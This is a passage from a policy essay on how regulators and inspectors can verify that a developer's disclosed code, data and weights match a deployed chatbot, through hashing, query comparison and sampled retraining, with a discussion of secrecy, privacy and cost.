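An inspector who receives code, data and weights still needs to confirm that they belong to the chatbot the public uses. Checking the weights is the easier part. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters, calculated from a file, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. An inspector with access to the hosting servers can hash the weights there and compare the result with the hash of the disclosed copy. The same check works for the system prompt and the application code.

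An inspector without access to the servers can compare the public chatbot with a private copy by sending both the same questions. If their answers would differ on 1% of questions, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of revealing at least one difference. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the inspector should compare token probabilities or repeat each question many times. The test is unreliable if the developer can recognise the inspector's questions and answer them with a different model. The EU's implementing regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access.

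A match is valid only at the time of the check, because operators can change a system prompt within minutes. Even xAI's published prompts did not include the lines it blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025.

It is considerably harder to show that particular code and data produced the weights. Retraining is practical for a small welfare model. For a large language model it would be extremely expensive, and the result would not match exactly, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical training runs differ slightly. A cheaper check would have these steps:

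1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and gives the inspector hashes of the checkpoints, the training code and the data in its original order.
2. The inspector chooses some stretches of training at random, after the developer has committed to the hashes.
3. The developer hands over the material for those stretches, and the inspector repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next.
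4. The inspector compares the new weights with the saved ones. The difference should be no larger than between two honest repeats.

Like the sealed commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules, the hashes prevent the developer from replacing the data after learning which stretches the inspector has chosen. The inspector should also check that training began from random weights, because the developer could otherwise have trained the model on secret data before the first checkpoint.

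Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 equal stretches and conceals some of the data used in ten of them. An inspector who repeated 50 stretches at random would use 5% of the original computation and have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 stretches, over a quarter of the training. A very small change to the data might escape notice even in a repeated stretch, because its effect on the weights could be smaller than the normal variation between runs. Post-training usually takes much less computation than pretraining, so an inspector might repeat all of post-training and only a sample of pretraining.

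None of the rules described above requires a proof like this. China's standard suggests checking at least 1,000 items of self-collected data for records such as timestamps and sources. This check helps establish where the text came from, but not which model trained on it. The EU relies mainly on fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines may deter a company from lying, but they're less useful when the company doesn't know what its own system contains, as in xAI's account of the Grok posts.

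### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this material secret. Choosing and filtering data takes a lot of work, and a competitor who knew the exact method could benefit without doing that work. The Commission accepts this argument in its notice on public summaries, so developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of data or how they curate it. But an auditor looking for bias needs much the same information, including the proportions of different sources and the thresholds of the filters.

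Trade secrecy is a much stronger argument against publication than against inspection. The Commission's outside experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission checks them for contracts or other ties with the developer going back at least 12 months. However, this limits inspection to a few people. Outsiders measured the bias in Rotterdam's model, discovered the dialect prejudice and noticed Google's warnings about Africans, and none of them would have been an obvious choice for an official panel. Developers could help such people without revealing everything about how they build their models by publishing their word lists and the share of text that each filter removes for different groups and dialects.

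Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish the data itself. A web corpus contains personal information about people who never agreed to its use, and welfare records are even more sensitive. Rotterdam tried to withhold its training records for this reason. But inspectors can work with private data on the developer's premises, or send in tests and receive only totals. With the second method, they have to trust whoever runs the tests unless they can supervise the work.

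The work required depends on the type of inspection. Checking 4,000 documents at a minute each takes about 67 hours, which almost any developer can manage. The EU also makes its summary easier for small companies, which need to list only the top 5% of scraped websites or the top 1,000. Repeating a quarter of a large model's pretraining takes far more resources, and a regulator could probably justify it only with good reason to suspect that a developer had concealed something.
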